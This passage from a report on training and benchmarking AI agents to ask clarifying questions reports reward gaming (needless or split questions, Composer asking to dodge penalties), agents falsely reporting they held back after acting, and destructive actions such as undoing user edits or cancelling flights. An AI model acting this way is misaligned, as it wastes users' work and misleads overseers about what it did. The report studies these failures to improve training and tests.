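3. For each clarifying question, a second model plays each user in turn and writes a reply.
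4. The model answers again after each reply.
5. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. The direct answer gets a score in the same way, and wins any tie.
6. The researchers pair up the candidates and train the model to make the better one in each pair more likely.

For example, four users might ask who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th St*. Two mean the 1947 film, one means the 1994 remake and one means a television version. A direct answer about the 1947 film satisfies two of them. Asking which version they mean satisfies all four if the model knows every cast, but only two if it knows just the 1947 cast. Training favors the direct answer when the scores are tied, so the model learns to ask only when it can use the reply.

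The gains were largest for models that always asked. With this training, Llama 3 scored 36.5 on the full test, compared with 24.8 when it answered directly. A version that chose whether to ask scored 29.1. Llama 2 was right 61.9% of the time about when it could safely answer at once, compared with 55.4% for random choices with the same share of direct answers. It was hardly better than chance at matching people's labels of which questions were ambiguous.

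Asking clarifying questions raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 on questions with only one correct answer, where the user had nothing to clarify. This gain is suspicious because the model playing the user had access to the answer, so its replies may have contained hints. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that stated the answer, but that wouldn't catch subtler hints. They conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer more generally.

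Wu and colleagues extend the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, they simulate several ways the conversation might continue, then average

task score − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement score

The task score measures the final document, program or solution. Length is the amount of text in the conversation, weighted by λ. Another model scores engagement from 0 to 1. A question can therefore receive a high reward if it leads to a better result, even though it contributes nothing to the task by itself.

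Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. In one version, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 9.3% to 13.0%, and accuracy on difficult maths problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%. Prompting the original model to ask more questions raised the same scores to 11.0% and 12.5%, but it sometimes asked unnecessary questions. The researchers also had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. This is good evidence that a model can learn something useful from simulated users, at least for writing.

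### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

Simulating whole conversations takes a lot of computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards each question as soon as the user replies. Write *x* for everything that has happened so far, *Q* for the question, *A* for the answer, and *G* for a written statement of what the user really wants, *L* tokens long. The reward is

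*R* = [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)] / *L*

The model that asks the questions also supplies the probabilities. If it gives each token of the manager's true goal a probability of 0.5 before asking what "old" means and 0.8 after the answer, the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. Not asking earns zero, and a question that lowers the probability of the true goal earns a negative reward. During training, the model writes several candidate questions at the same point, and a simulated user answers each one. Training then makes the candidates that score above the group's average more likely.

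The researchers trained a very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. Training cut its questions from 4.2 per task to 1.3. The agent completed 17.8% of tasks, compared with 14.9% when the untrained model asked the questions and 15.4% with no questions. When the researchers replaced the reward with another model's rating of each question, the agent completed only 13.2%, so a question that reads well may not help. These differences are small, though, and the airline half of the test had only 50 tasks.

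Without the subtraction in the formula, a question gets a high reward whenever the goal is already obvious, whether or not the answer added anything. An agent trained with this reward completed 12.8% of tasks.

### Measuring what a question adds

An answer can be informative without changing what the agent does, as with asking which of eight colleagues created a folder. Huang and colleagues therefore designed CLEAT to measure a question by its effect on the task:

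value of a question = average score after asking it − average score when the agent carries on

To estimate the value of a question, the researchers run the same agent several times from the same point, with the same hidden goal. Suppose it books a suitable flight in two runs out of five when it carries on, and in four out of five when it first asks about the traveller's arrival deadline. The question's value is the difference in success rate, 0.4. An agent that carries on may still ask questions later, so if it would have asked about the deadline anyway, the value is close to zero.

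These measurements train two models. A small controller learns to predict the value of each question, and the agent learns from the scores of its own runs. The controller then suggests which questions to try next, the researchers measure their value with the improved agent, and the cycle repeats. It has to repeat because a question's value changes as the agent gets better at using answers or managing without them. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. REVOIR makes a similar judgment by simulating replies before every step, which CLEAT doesn't need to do because it has already learned to predict the value of a question.

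The table compares CLEAT with other ways of training Qwen3-4B. AskMind is a set of questions with missing details.

| Training | Trip planning | Airline service | Judging whether to ask (IN3) | AskMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 23.8% | 65.7% | 38.7% |
| Task results only | 42.3% | 24.3% | 66.1% | 39.7% |
| Information gain | 43.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| Imitating good examples | 50.5% | 25.8% | 77.5% | 43.9% |
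| CLEAT | 63.7% | 35.0% | 84.0% | 48.4% |

Huang and colleagues also tested using information gain to choose which questions their method tries. Compared with no guidance, it raised scores in four of six settings but lowered them by 3.3 points in airline service and 2.0 in telecoms support. Predicted value did better than information gain in all six. Informative questions may have used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

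The agent itself had also learned to ask better questions, and still scored 59.5% at trip planning without the controller. But it can't easily learn this way from real people, because nobody will have the same conversation ten times with the same goal. The controller chooses from a fixed list of topics, so it can't learn to ask about a legal hold if legal holds aren't on the list.

### Scoring questions against a checklist

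Zhao and colleagues created AskMind as part of AskBench. They took exam-style questions and removed details, such as a patient's age, or inserted confident false claims. Each altered question comes with a checklist of what the model must ask about or correct. A judge model gives a score after every message. Answering too early loses 2 points. A question that covers nothing on the checklist loses 0.8, one that covers some of the items earns 0.8, and one that covers them all earns 1. On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1, and another question loses 2.

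Training Qwen2.5-7B with these scores raised its accuracy on questions with missing details from 33.2% to 61.5%. In the conversations where it gave an answer, it had collected every missing detail 67.9% of the time, up from 21.4% before training.

The model also started asking about requests that were already clear. On IN3, the share of clear instructions it handled without a question fell from 100% to 62.5%, which probably means it asked unnecessarily in three of eight tasks. The training data would explain this, because every request in it lacked something or contained a false claim, so the model could do well without learning to recognise a complete request.

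The gains may also be smaller than they appear. After training, the model's accuracy on ordinary, complete medical exam questions rose from 65.3% to 93.6%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second version, trained to correct false claims, reached 99.2%. Practice in asking questions can't plausibly teach a small model that much medicine, so it may have seen similar exam questions during training. It may also have learned to give answers that the judge scores highly, because the same judge was used in training and testing. However, Zhao and colleagues report that verdicts on final answers were stable when they checked them with other judges.

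### What each response needs

These methods mainly teach agents to ask. Teaching them to choose a default or a conservative action requires different training data. The proposed designs below build on existing experiments but still need testing.

To learn when to ask, an agent needs matched requests, some complete and some incomplete, as in the tests by Matsnev and by Vijayvargiya and colleagues. Simple pairs aren't enough, because an agent could learn to ask whenever it sees a vague word. A better set would keep the wording the same and change the situation:

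| Request | Situation | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete the exports from before 2025" | The folders have clear dates | Delete |
| "Delete the old exports" | A written policy defines "old" | Look it up, then delete |
| "Delete the old exports" | Every folder is from 2019 | Delete |
| "Delete the old exports" | The dates vary and nothing defines "old" | Ask |

An agent that always asked about "old" would be wrong in two of the three situations where the word appears. The second row also trains the agent to look before asking. The set would cover linguistic ambiguity. A similar set could cover underspecified goals by removing a required result or a constraint.

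To learn defaults, an agent needs to know what people accept without correction. Cursor trains its Composer coding model partly on data of this kind, using real users' responses to the model's edits. According to daily.dev's *improving composer through real time rl*, Cursor can release a retrained version every five hours. With this training, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

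But people may seem to accept an assumption only because they didn't read it. Suppose an agent reports 100 assumptions and its principals correct 10. If they read only half of the reports, they corrected 10 of the 50 they saw, so the default suited about 80% of people, not 90%. Developers should therefore record whether the principal saw each assumption, and occasionally ask directly about one that nobody corrected.

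To teach an agent to act conservatively, the training environment has to score damage as well as completed work. OpenAI has done this for one type of damage, the loss of a user's edits. It noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across such edits. When training GPT-5.3-Codex, it had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not undoing them.

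*The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's blog, quotes OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which behaved destructively in 0.019% of simulations, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. The model tended to treat actions as allowed unless someone had clearly prohibited them. Even at these low rates, an agent that millions of people use will destroy some of their work.

A more general environment could use the checks that Ji and colleagues built for maintenance tasks, which detect when an agent acts on the wrong target or oversteps. When an agent doesn't act, they also record whether it asked, refused, deferred the work or returned nothing. A training version could take its scores from the two-folder example. The agent would gain 10 points for deleting the right folder, lose 40 for deleting the wrong one, and lose 2 for asking a question, which a simulated user would answer. With these scores,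 the agent would learn to ask when it is 80% sure and to act when it is 99% sure.

The existing methods cover the four kinds of uncertainty unevenly:

| Kind of uncertainty | Training that partly covers it | Data still needed |
|---|---|---|
| World-state uncertainty | Task rewards, when looking something up improves the result | Outdated records, and facts that show an action would do damage |
| Linguistic ambiguity | Simulated later turns | Ambiguous requests to change something, not only to answer a question |
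| Underspecified goal | CLEAT and AskBench | Constraints that nobody mentioned |
| Unknown preference | CLEAT's trip planning and Cursor's user data | People who don't mind or haven't decided |

The shortage is worst for unknown preferences. The methods that use simulated users give each user a goal or a correct answer in advance, so they can't teach an agent to accept that someone has no preference. Kim and colleagues built simulated users that discover what they like as they go, but even their preferences exist from the start. Researchers could collect better data by asking real people about the same choice twice, a week apart and in different words. If the answers changed, training should reward the agent as much for choosing an easily reversible default as for asking a question.

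### How agents can game the rewards

An agent learns whatever raises its score, which may not be what the developer intended. For example, it can learn to ask needless questions. Zhao and colleagues' second model, trained to correct false claims, asked at least one unnecessary question in 46.3% of those conversations after it had dealt with everything on the checklist, compared with 0.8% for the original model. The scoring may also encourage a model to spread its questions over several messages. If training adds up the scores for each message, covering half the checklist in one message and half in the next scores 1.6, while covering it all at once scores 1.

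Rewarding engagement has a similar risk. In Wu and colleagues' document-editing test, the version with the highest engagement score, 92 out of 100, produced documents less like the intended ones than a version that scored 78. The methods have partial safeguards against needless questions. Zhang and colleagues choose the direct answer when there is a tie, Wu and colleagues penalise length, and CLEAT gives a question value only if asking it is better than carrying on.

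An agent can also learn to ask questions to avoid penalties. Cursor's reward depended partly on the edits Composer made, and the model couldn't lose points for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop asking and start editing. The share of conversations with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

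For the exports, the equivalent would be "Are you sure you want to delete these folders?" The manager will nearly always say yes, so the agent learns almost nothing, but a mistake now looks like the manager's decision. Training could discourage this by deducting points for damage even when the simulated user approved the action, unless the agent had first warned the user of the risk. The agent should also lose points for unfinished work, since otherwise it could avoid every penalty by never finishing.

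Agents can also exploit rewards for defaults and caution. If an agent earns points for assumptions that nobody corrects, it can score well by mentioning them where nobody will look, which is another reason to count only assumptions the principal saw. If it earns points for never undoing a user's edits, it may leave a faulty edit in place when the user wants it removed, so training should include tasks where undoing an edit is correct.

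Finally, an agent can adapt to the habits of a particular simulated user. If that user reveals the whole goal when asked "Can you tell me more?", the agent has no reason to learn a better question. The researchers who reward information gain found that a helpful simulator made such cheating easy, so they trained with a strict one that gives details only when asked specific, relevant questions. Zhang and colleagues used one model to play the user in training and a different one, GPT-4, in testing.

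A strict simulator may teach the opposite bad habit of asking only about one named detail at a time. Real managers can often answer an open question such as "Is there any reason to keep some of these?", but an agent with this habit may never ask one. It would be safer to train with a mix of simulated users, including some who volunteer information, some who misremember, some who don't care and some who never reply.

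## Testing whether an agent asks at the right times

After training an agent, a developer has to test whether it asks about the right things. The easiest thing to measure is how often it asks, but two agents that ask equally often can differ greatly in how much time they save.

Suppose a manager sends an agent 100 requests, and 20 of them leave out something that only the manager knows. When the agent doesn't ask about one of these 20, it guesses wrong half the time, and each wrong guess wastes 40 minutes. A question takes 2 minutes and always gets a correct answer. The table compares four made-up agents that ask at most one question per request.

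| Agent | Necessary questions | Unnecessary questions | Precision | Recall | F1 | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 18 | 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80 |
| Random | 4 | 16 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 360 |
| Always asks | 20 | 80 | 20% | 100% | 33% | 200 |
| Reluctant | 8 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 57% | 256 |

The selective agent and the random one both ask a question on about 20% of requests, but the random one loses more than four times as much time.

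*Precision* is the share of an agent's questions that were necessary, and *recall* is the share of the necessary questions that it asked. Over-asking lowers precision and under-asking lowers recall. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything or almost nothing. But F1 doesn't measure how much time each mistake wastes. The reluctant agent has a much higher F1 than the one that always asks, yet it loses more time, because a missed question wastes 20 minutes on average and an unnecessary one wastes only 2. If a wrong guess wasted 4 minutes instead of 40, the F1 scores would stay the same, but the reluctant agent would lose only 40 minutes, compared with 44 for the selective agent and 200 for the one that always asks.

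### Success, damage and effort

A developer can measure what questions achieve by running the same tasks under three conditions: with full instructions, with information missing and nobody to ask, and with information missing and someone to ask. If *F*, *N* and *A* are the success rates under these conditions, the share of lost success that the agent recovers by asking is

(*A* − *N*) / (*F* − *N*)

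On one set of tool-use tasks in LHAW, a benchmark by Pu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 100% with full instructions, 47% with information missing, and 78% when information was missing but it could ask a simulated user. Being able to ask therefore recovered 31 of the 53 percentage points it had lost, or 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rates under the same three conditions were 87%, 39% and 71%, so it recovered 67% of its loss.

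This measure counts every failure equally, whether the agent left a folder alone or destroyed it, so a test should also record damage. In the made-up example, an agent that never asked would waste 400 minutes through wrong guesses. The selective agent's questions prevent 360 of those wasted minutes and the random agent's prevent 80, though each agent takes 40 minutes of the manager's time.

User effort depends on how an agent groups its questions as well as how many it asks. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave coding agents programming problems with details missing and a scripted user to ask. GPT5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing details, on average 1.5 turns into the conversation, while Qwen2.5-Coder obtained 64% and took 2.4 turns. GPT5-Coder tended to ask related questions together, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the type of data, wait for the answer, and only then ask about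 the sort order.

The average number of turns covers only the details an agent obtained, so CodeLlama-70B looks efficient at 1.6 turns even though it obtained only 39% of all the details. The benchmark therefore also has a combined score, which gives full credit for a detail obtained in the first turn, 0.63 for the second, 0.5 for the third, and nothing for a detail the agent never obtained. The score still favours sending twenty questions at once over sending two and then one more, so a developer should also count the words the user has to read and write.

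### Sorting gaps by whether they matter

To calculate precision, testers have to know which questions were necessary. Pu and colleagues determined this by removing information from requests, running agents on each request several times, and classifying each gap by the results. A gap is *outcome-critical* if every run fails, *divergent* if some runs succeed but the results vary, and *benign* if every run succeeds. They discarded requests that had become a different but sensible task. For example, without its age range, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes a valid request for all users.

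The finished benchmark has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. An agent should usually ask about the outcome-critical variants and seldom about the benign ones. The table shows how much a simulated user helped two models on the tool-use tasks, measured by the share of variants on which at least one of three runs succeeded.

| Class of gap | Opus 4.5, nobody to ask | Opus 4.5, with a user | GPT-5.2, nobody to ask | GPT-5.2, with a user |
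|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 14% | 70% | 14% | 76% |
| Divergent | 73% | 77% | 53% | 63% |
| Benign | 90% | 100% | 95% | 85% |

Most of the benefit came from gaps that had caused every run to fail. GPT-5.2 did worse on benign gaps when it could ask, but by only two variants out of 20.

On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points from being able to ask, but Sonnet asked fewer than half as many questions. Pu and colleagues divided each model's gain by its total number of questions, which gave 0.17 points per question for Sonnet and 0.07 for GPT-5.2.

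Gain per question can also favor an agent that asks too little. On simulated office work, Gemini 3 Pro had the best gain per question of any model, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points overall. GPT-5.2 gained 0.04 per question but 6.5 points overall. If each question takes a few seconds and a failed task wastes an afternoon, GPT-5.2 is more useful.

The average also hides diminishing returns. In another experiment, Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer or that the user was a busy executive. It asked the executive 124 questions, and its progress score rose by 16.7 points. It asked the waiting user 266, and the score rose by 25.6. The first 124 questions therefore added about 0.13 points each, and the other 142 added about 0.06. A developer deciding whether an agent should ask more needs the second figure.

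The classes also depend on which agents the testers use to create them. Without an answer, GPT-5.2 succeeded on none of the coding tasks labelled outcome-critical, but Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 45% of them. A question about one of those gaps may therefore be necessary for one model but not for another. Testers should sort the gaps again for each new generation of models, since stronger models will probably be able to infer more of the missing information.

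### Penalising needless and missed questions

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) directly scores each question an agent asks. It has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. People edited each task to add three to five gaps, 1,131 in total. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value is missing, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California schools that names southern ones.

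An agent can ask questions of a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. A language model compares each question with a list of the gaps. The tool gives the missing information if the question is about a listed gap, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Precision is the share of questions about a listed gap, and recall is the share of gaps the agent resolved. If an agent asks 50 questions, of which four are relevant, and resolves four of five gaps, it has 80% recall but 8% precision. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is only 14.5%.

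The table shows the results. A task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and type of task | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
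| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Precision and recall help explain why models fail. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had the same precision, but GPT-5.4 found less than a quarter of the gaps. Gemini found almost as many gaps as Opus but asked more irrelevant questions. A developer would need to correct GPT-5.4 and Gemini in different ways, and couldn't tell that from how often each model asks.

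The fall in completed tasks looks large partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to complete a task. Suppose a task has four gaps and an agent has a 61.2% chance of finding each one, independently. It would find all four 14% of the time in a single attempt, and 36% of the time in at least one of three attempts. Opus completed 39.3% of tasks, so finding about three gaps in five is enough to explain a result that low.

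A higher F1 doesn't always mean more completed tasks, either. On the software tasks, Opus had the lowest F1 but completed the most tasks. Its lead over Gemini was only about six tasks out of 150, so it may be due to chance. But irrelevant questions lower F1 without preventing an agent from finishing, so testers need both measures.

When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus the database requests but no access to the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The agent could find most of the gaps only by looking at the data. A test that gives agents only the request would therefore miss much of their ability to notice missing information.

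The published definition of precision credits every question about a listed gap, so an agent could raise its score by repeating a question that had already worked. Every task also contains at least three gaps, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent refrains from asking questions when a request is complete.

Trinh and colleagues fixed the first weakness when they used the scores for training. A question about an unresolved gap earned 0.3 points, while an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, so the rewards still allow a fair amount of over-asking. The model also earned a reward at the end for the share of gaps it found. A 32-billion-parameter model improved in both precision and recall, and training on one type of task also helped with the other. This suggests that the model learned something more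 general than which details are usually missing from database queries.

### Pairs that need opposite responses

*AgentAbstain* includes complete requests, which HiL-Bench lacks. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single respect, so that the agent should go ahead with one but stop and either refuse or ask for clarification on the other. In one example, the user wants a briefing based on an approved 2024 document. The agent should stop when the file's own data gives the version as 2024 but the official registry lists 2025.

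An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%, but they made different mistakes. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks where it should have gone ahead, but stopped in only 65.4% of those where it should have stopped. Opus was right in 76.5% of the first group and 79.0% of the second. A developer choosing an agent to delete files would probably prefer Opus.

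On average, models got only 28% of pairs right when the evidence conflicted, but 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool. They stopped correctly about as often in tasks that would have changed something (58.5%) as in tasks that only asked for information (61.8%). Similarly, Ji and colleagues found that agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread as when it could not.

The benchmark checks both what an agent did and what it told the user. In 2.6% of the tasks where it should have stopped, the agent carried out the action and then reported that it had held back. On tasks that would change something, GPT-5.1 did this about one time in ten. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Testers who read only the final messages would have counted many of these runs as successes. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent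 did no harm but didn't explain the problem, so the user wouldn't have known what to fix.

The benchmark gives a refusal the same credit as a question, so it can't show whether an agent asks for the right information. On tasks where the agent should stop, one that always wrote "I can't do this" would score as well as one that identified the missing detail. HiL-Bench checks the content of questions, so the two tests are most useful together.

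### Simulated users and real people

LHAW, HiL-Bench and ClarEval use software to play the person who answers the agent's questions. Tang and colleagues compared such software with the 19 people who played the operator in Ask2Decide. The participants read notes containing the facts missing from the agent's records, answered the agent in their own words, and accepted or rejected its plans. They completed 79 sessions and wrote 321 replies.

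As mentioned earlier, the people left out the correcting fact in 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, while an ordinary simulated operator (a language model with a single prompt) left it out in 7%. This difference matters most for tests that score an agent after it has had a chance to correct its work.

Suppose one agent asks good questions and gets its first plan right 80% of the time, while another asks poor ones and gets it right 40% of the time. Each can revise a wrong plan once, and the revision succeeds if the reply includes the missing fact. With the simulated operator, their final success rates would be 98.6% and 95.8%. With people, they would be 91.4% and 74.2%. The helpful simulator raises the poor questioner's rate by 21.6 points and the good questioner's by only 7.2, which makes the two agents look almost equally good.

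The measured effect on final plans was smaller than this example suggests. Final plans were impossible to carry out in 6.1% of runs with the simulated operator and 7.6% of sessions with people. The agent could revise twice, and a rejection alone shows that something is wrong. First plans were impossible to carry out more often with the simulator (48.5%) than with people (32.9%), perhaps partly because people disclosed slightly more facts per reply. An unrealistic simulator can therefore make an agent look better or worse, depending on whether testers score its first plan or its final one.

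Tang and colleagues used the human replies to build a second simulator that varies its behaviour at about the rates they had observed. This simulator left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. On 24 tasks, the agent's final plan was the best possible in 20 with the new simulator and 17 with the ordinary one, but it was impossible to carry out slightly more often (four tasks compared with three). Replacing the simulator therefore doesn't simply lower scores. Tang and colleagues judge an agent's questions by its first plan and report the final plan separately as a measure of recovery. This avoids giving the agent credit for facts that the operator supplied only after a mistake.

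The human figures are uncertain too, because the participants weren't professional dispatchers, and the app checked each plan for them and offered hints about which note a question concerned. Someone who knows the work well might explain a mistake more fully, or be too busy to explain it at all.

Other comparisons with people also found that simulated users are too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The simulators tended to cooperate too readily and give all their information at the start. They rarely seemed unsure, and when the agent made an error, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of similarity to human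 users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for one group of people measured against another. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users.

Simulators that give the agent all the information at the start are a particular problem for tests of asking, because the agent then has nothing to ask about. They also rarely test whether the agent can recognise a doubtful answer.

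*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two benchmarks with different simulators could therefore differ by about nine points for the same agent on the same tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues also tested the agent on 18 tasks with people in place of the simulated customer. They chose tasks of varying difficulty, measured by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with the simulator. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this difference is expected, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row may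 just have been unlucky. The average success rates across all difficulty levels were closer, at 50% with the simulator and 45.2% with people.

Success rates differed widely around that average. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was nearly 19 percentage points among those aged 55 and over. Tests that use a simulator with only one writing style could miss these differences, and an agent that learned when to ask from such a simulator might misread the people it serves least well.

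These comparisons suggest that the gains in LHAW are somewhat larger than they would be with real users, since its simulated user knows the original instructions and gives the missing details when asked. HiL-Bench also makes missing details easy to get, but its tool would probably reply "irrelevant question" to an open question that a real colleague could answer.

### Questions in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records of real work, about 500,000 Claude Code sessions, instead of relying on simulated people. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As tasks became more complex, how often it stopped on its own also increased faster than how often users interrupted it.

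In a separate sample, only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 21% were to get diagnostic information or test results, 12% to request missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval. The 13% figure probably understates how often Claude was unsure what the user wanted, because offering a choice between approaches is often a way to ask about preferences.

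Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before starting, may also affect how often it stops. Claude itself sorted the stops into categories. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before the current models.

The main difficulty is that nobody has a list of the questions Claude should have asked, so Anthropic can't calculate recall. Interruptions provide some evidence. When users interrupted Claude, they supplied missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time. Claude could have asked for some of that information, but some corrections probably concerned mistakes it had no reason to suspect.

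A developer could estimate precision by asking users, soon after a session, whether each question was worth answering. To estimate recall, reviewers could look at sessions without questions and count how often the user later had to correct something the agent could have asked about. They would miss errors that the user never noticed.

The cases that matter most are also rare in real use. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions on its public programming interface were irreversible, so a random sample of 1,000 actions would include about eight, and a test needs many more than that.

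### A proposed test

No benchmark described here covers all four kinds of uncertainty and all four responses. The following design is a proposal that developers would need to try before relying on its scores. It keeps the task and the wording of the request fixed and varies where the answer lies, whether anyone can reply, and whether the agent can undo its action.

For the exports, the manager's instruction would stay the same while the files, messages and settings around it changed. The next table shows a different place to put the answer for each kind of uncertainty.

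| Kind of uncertainty | Answer in the records | Answer with the manager | No answer yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-state: does anyone need the 2022 folder? | The scheduler lists a job that reads it | The manager has promised it to a colleague | The auditors will decide on Friday |
| Linguistic ambiguity: which exports are "old"? | The manager defined "old" in an earlier message | The manager has a particular date in mind | The manager hasn't chosen a cut-off |
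| Underspecified goal: what must the deletion log contain? | The auditors' letter lists the fields | The auditors told the manager by phone | The auditors haven't settled the format |
| Unknown preference: should the 2024 folders stay? | The manager's notes explain the choice | The manager has a view but hasn't written it down | The manager has no view |

Each of these 12 situations would have four versions, because someone either can or can't reply and the deletion either can or can't be undone, making 48 versions of one task. The agent must be able to find out which version it is in, or the test would partly measure luck. A calendar could show that the manager is away, the drive's settings could show whether it keeps deleted files, and an earlier message could show that the manager hasn't decided.

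The designers also have to choose values that make one response clearly best. The earlier two-folder example works if a question takes 5 minutes instead of 2, so that asking saves 5 minutes on average. Acting on the agent's guess is better if undoing a mistake takes only 3 minutes, because it saves 7.4. If a mistake is permanent and wastes 60 minutes, asking is best, and leaving both folders alone is better than guessing. With these values, the best responses would be:

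| Where the answer lies | Can anyone reply? | Mistake is easy to undo | Mistake is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the records | Yes or no | Look it up, then act | Look it up, then act |
| With the manager | Yes | Adopt a default and report it | Ask |
| With the manager | No | Adopt a default and report it | Leave the folders alone and report it |
| Nowhere yet | Yes or no | Adopt a default and report it | Leave the folders alone and report it |

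The best action depends on the values chosen. If a question took 1 minute instead of 5, asking would also be best when the manager could reply and the mistake was easy to undo. Other tasks would need their own values and conservative action, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email.

Designers should report each combination separately, because an average would depend on the test's mix of versions, which won't match anyone's real work. They could also borrow the paired scoring from AgentAbstain and give credit only when an agent responds correctly to two versions that differ in one respect. If the pair differs only in whether the drive keeps deleted files, an agent that never checks can't get both right.

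Complete requests would show whether the agent asks questions when nothing is missing. For every run, a program should record which files changed, what the agent told the manager, and how many minutes its questions took. The program should score the agent's first attempt, then report separately how well the agent recovers after being corrected.

Thirty tasks would produce 1,440 runs per agent, not counting the complete requests. That is enough to compare the broad combinations, but each of the 48 versions would have only 30 runs. This is too few to reliably distinguish an agent that is right half the time from one that is right 65% of the time. Testers would need more tasks before drawing conclusions about cases such as unknown preferences when nobody can reply.

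As in training, the simulated manager's replies should vary in how helpful and accurate they are. Real people should play the manager in a sample of runs, to check whether the simulated replies change which agent does best. It would also help to give the same tasks to experienced human assistants before testing any agents. If they disagree about whether to ask in a version, the designers should change its values or leave it out, because an agent shouldn't lose points for a choice that a good assistant might make.
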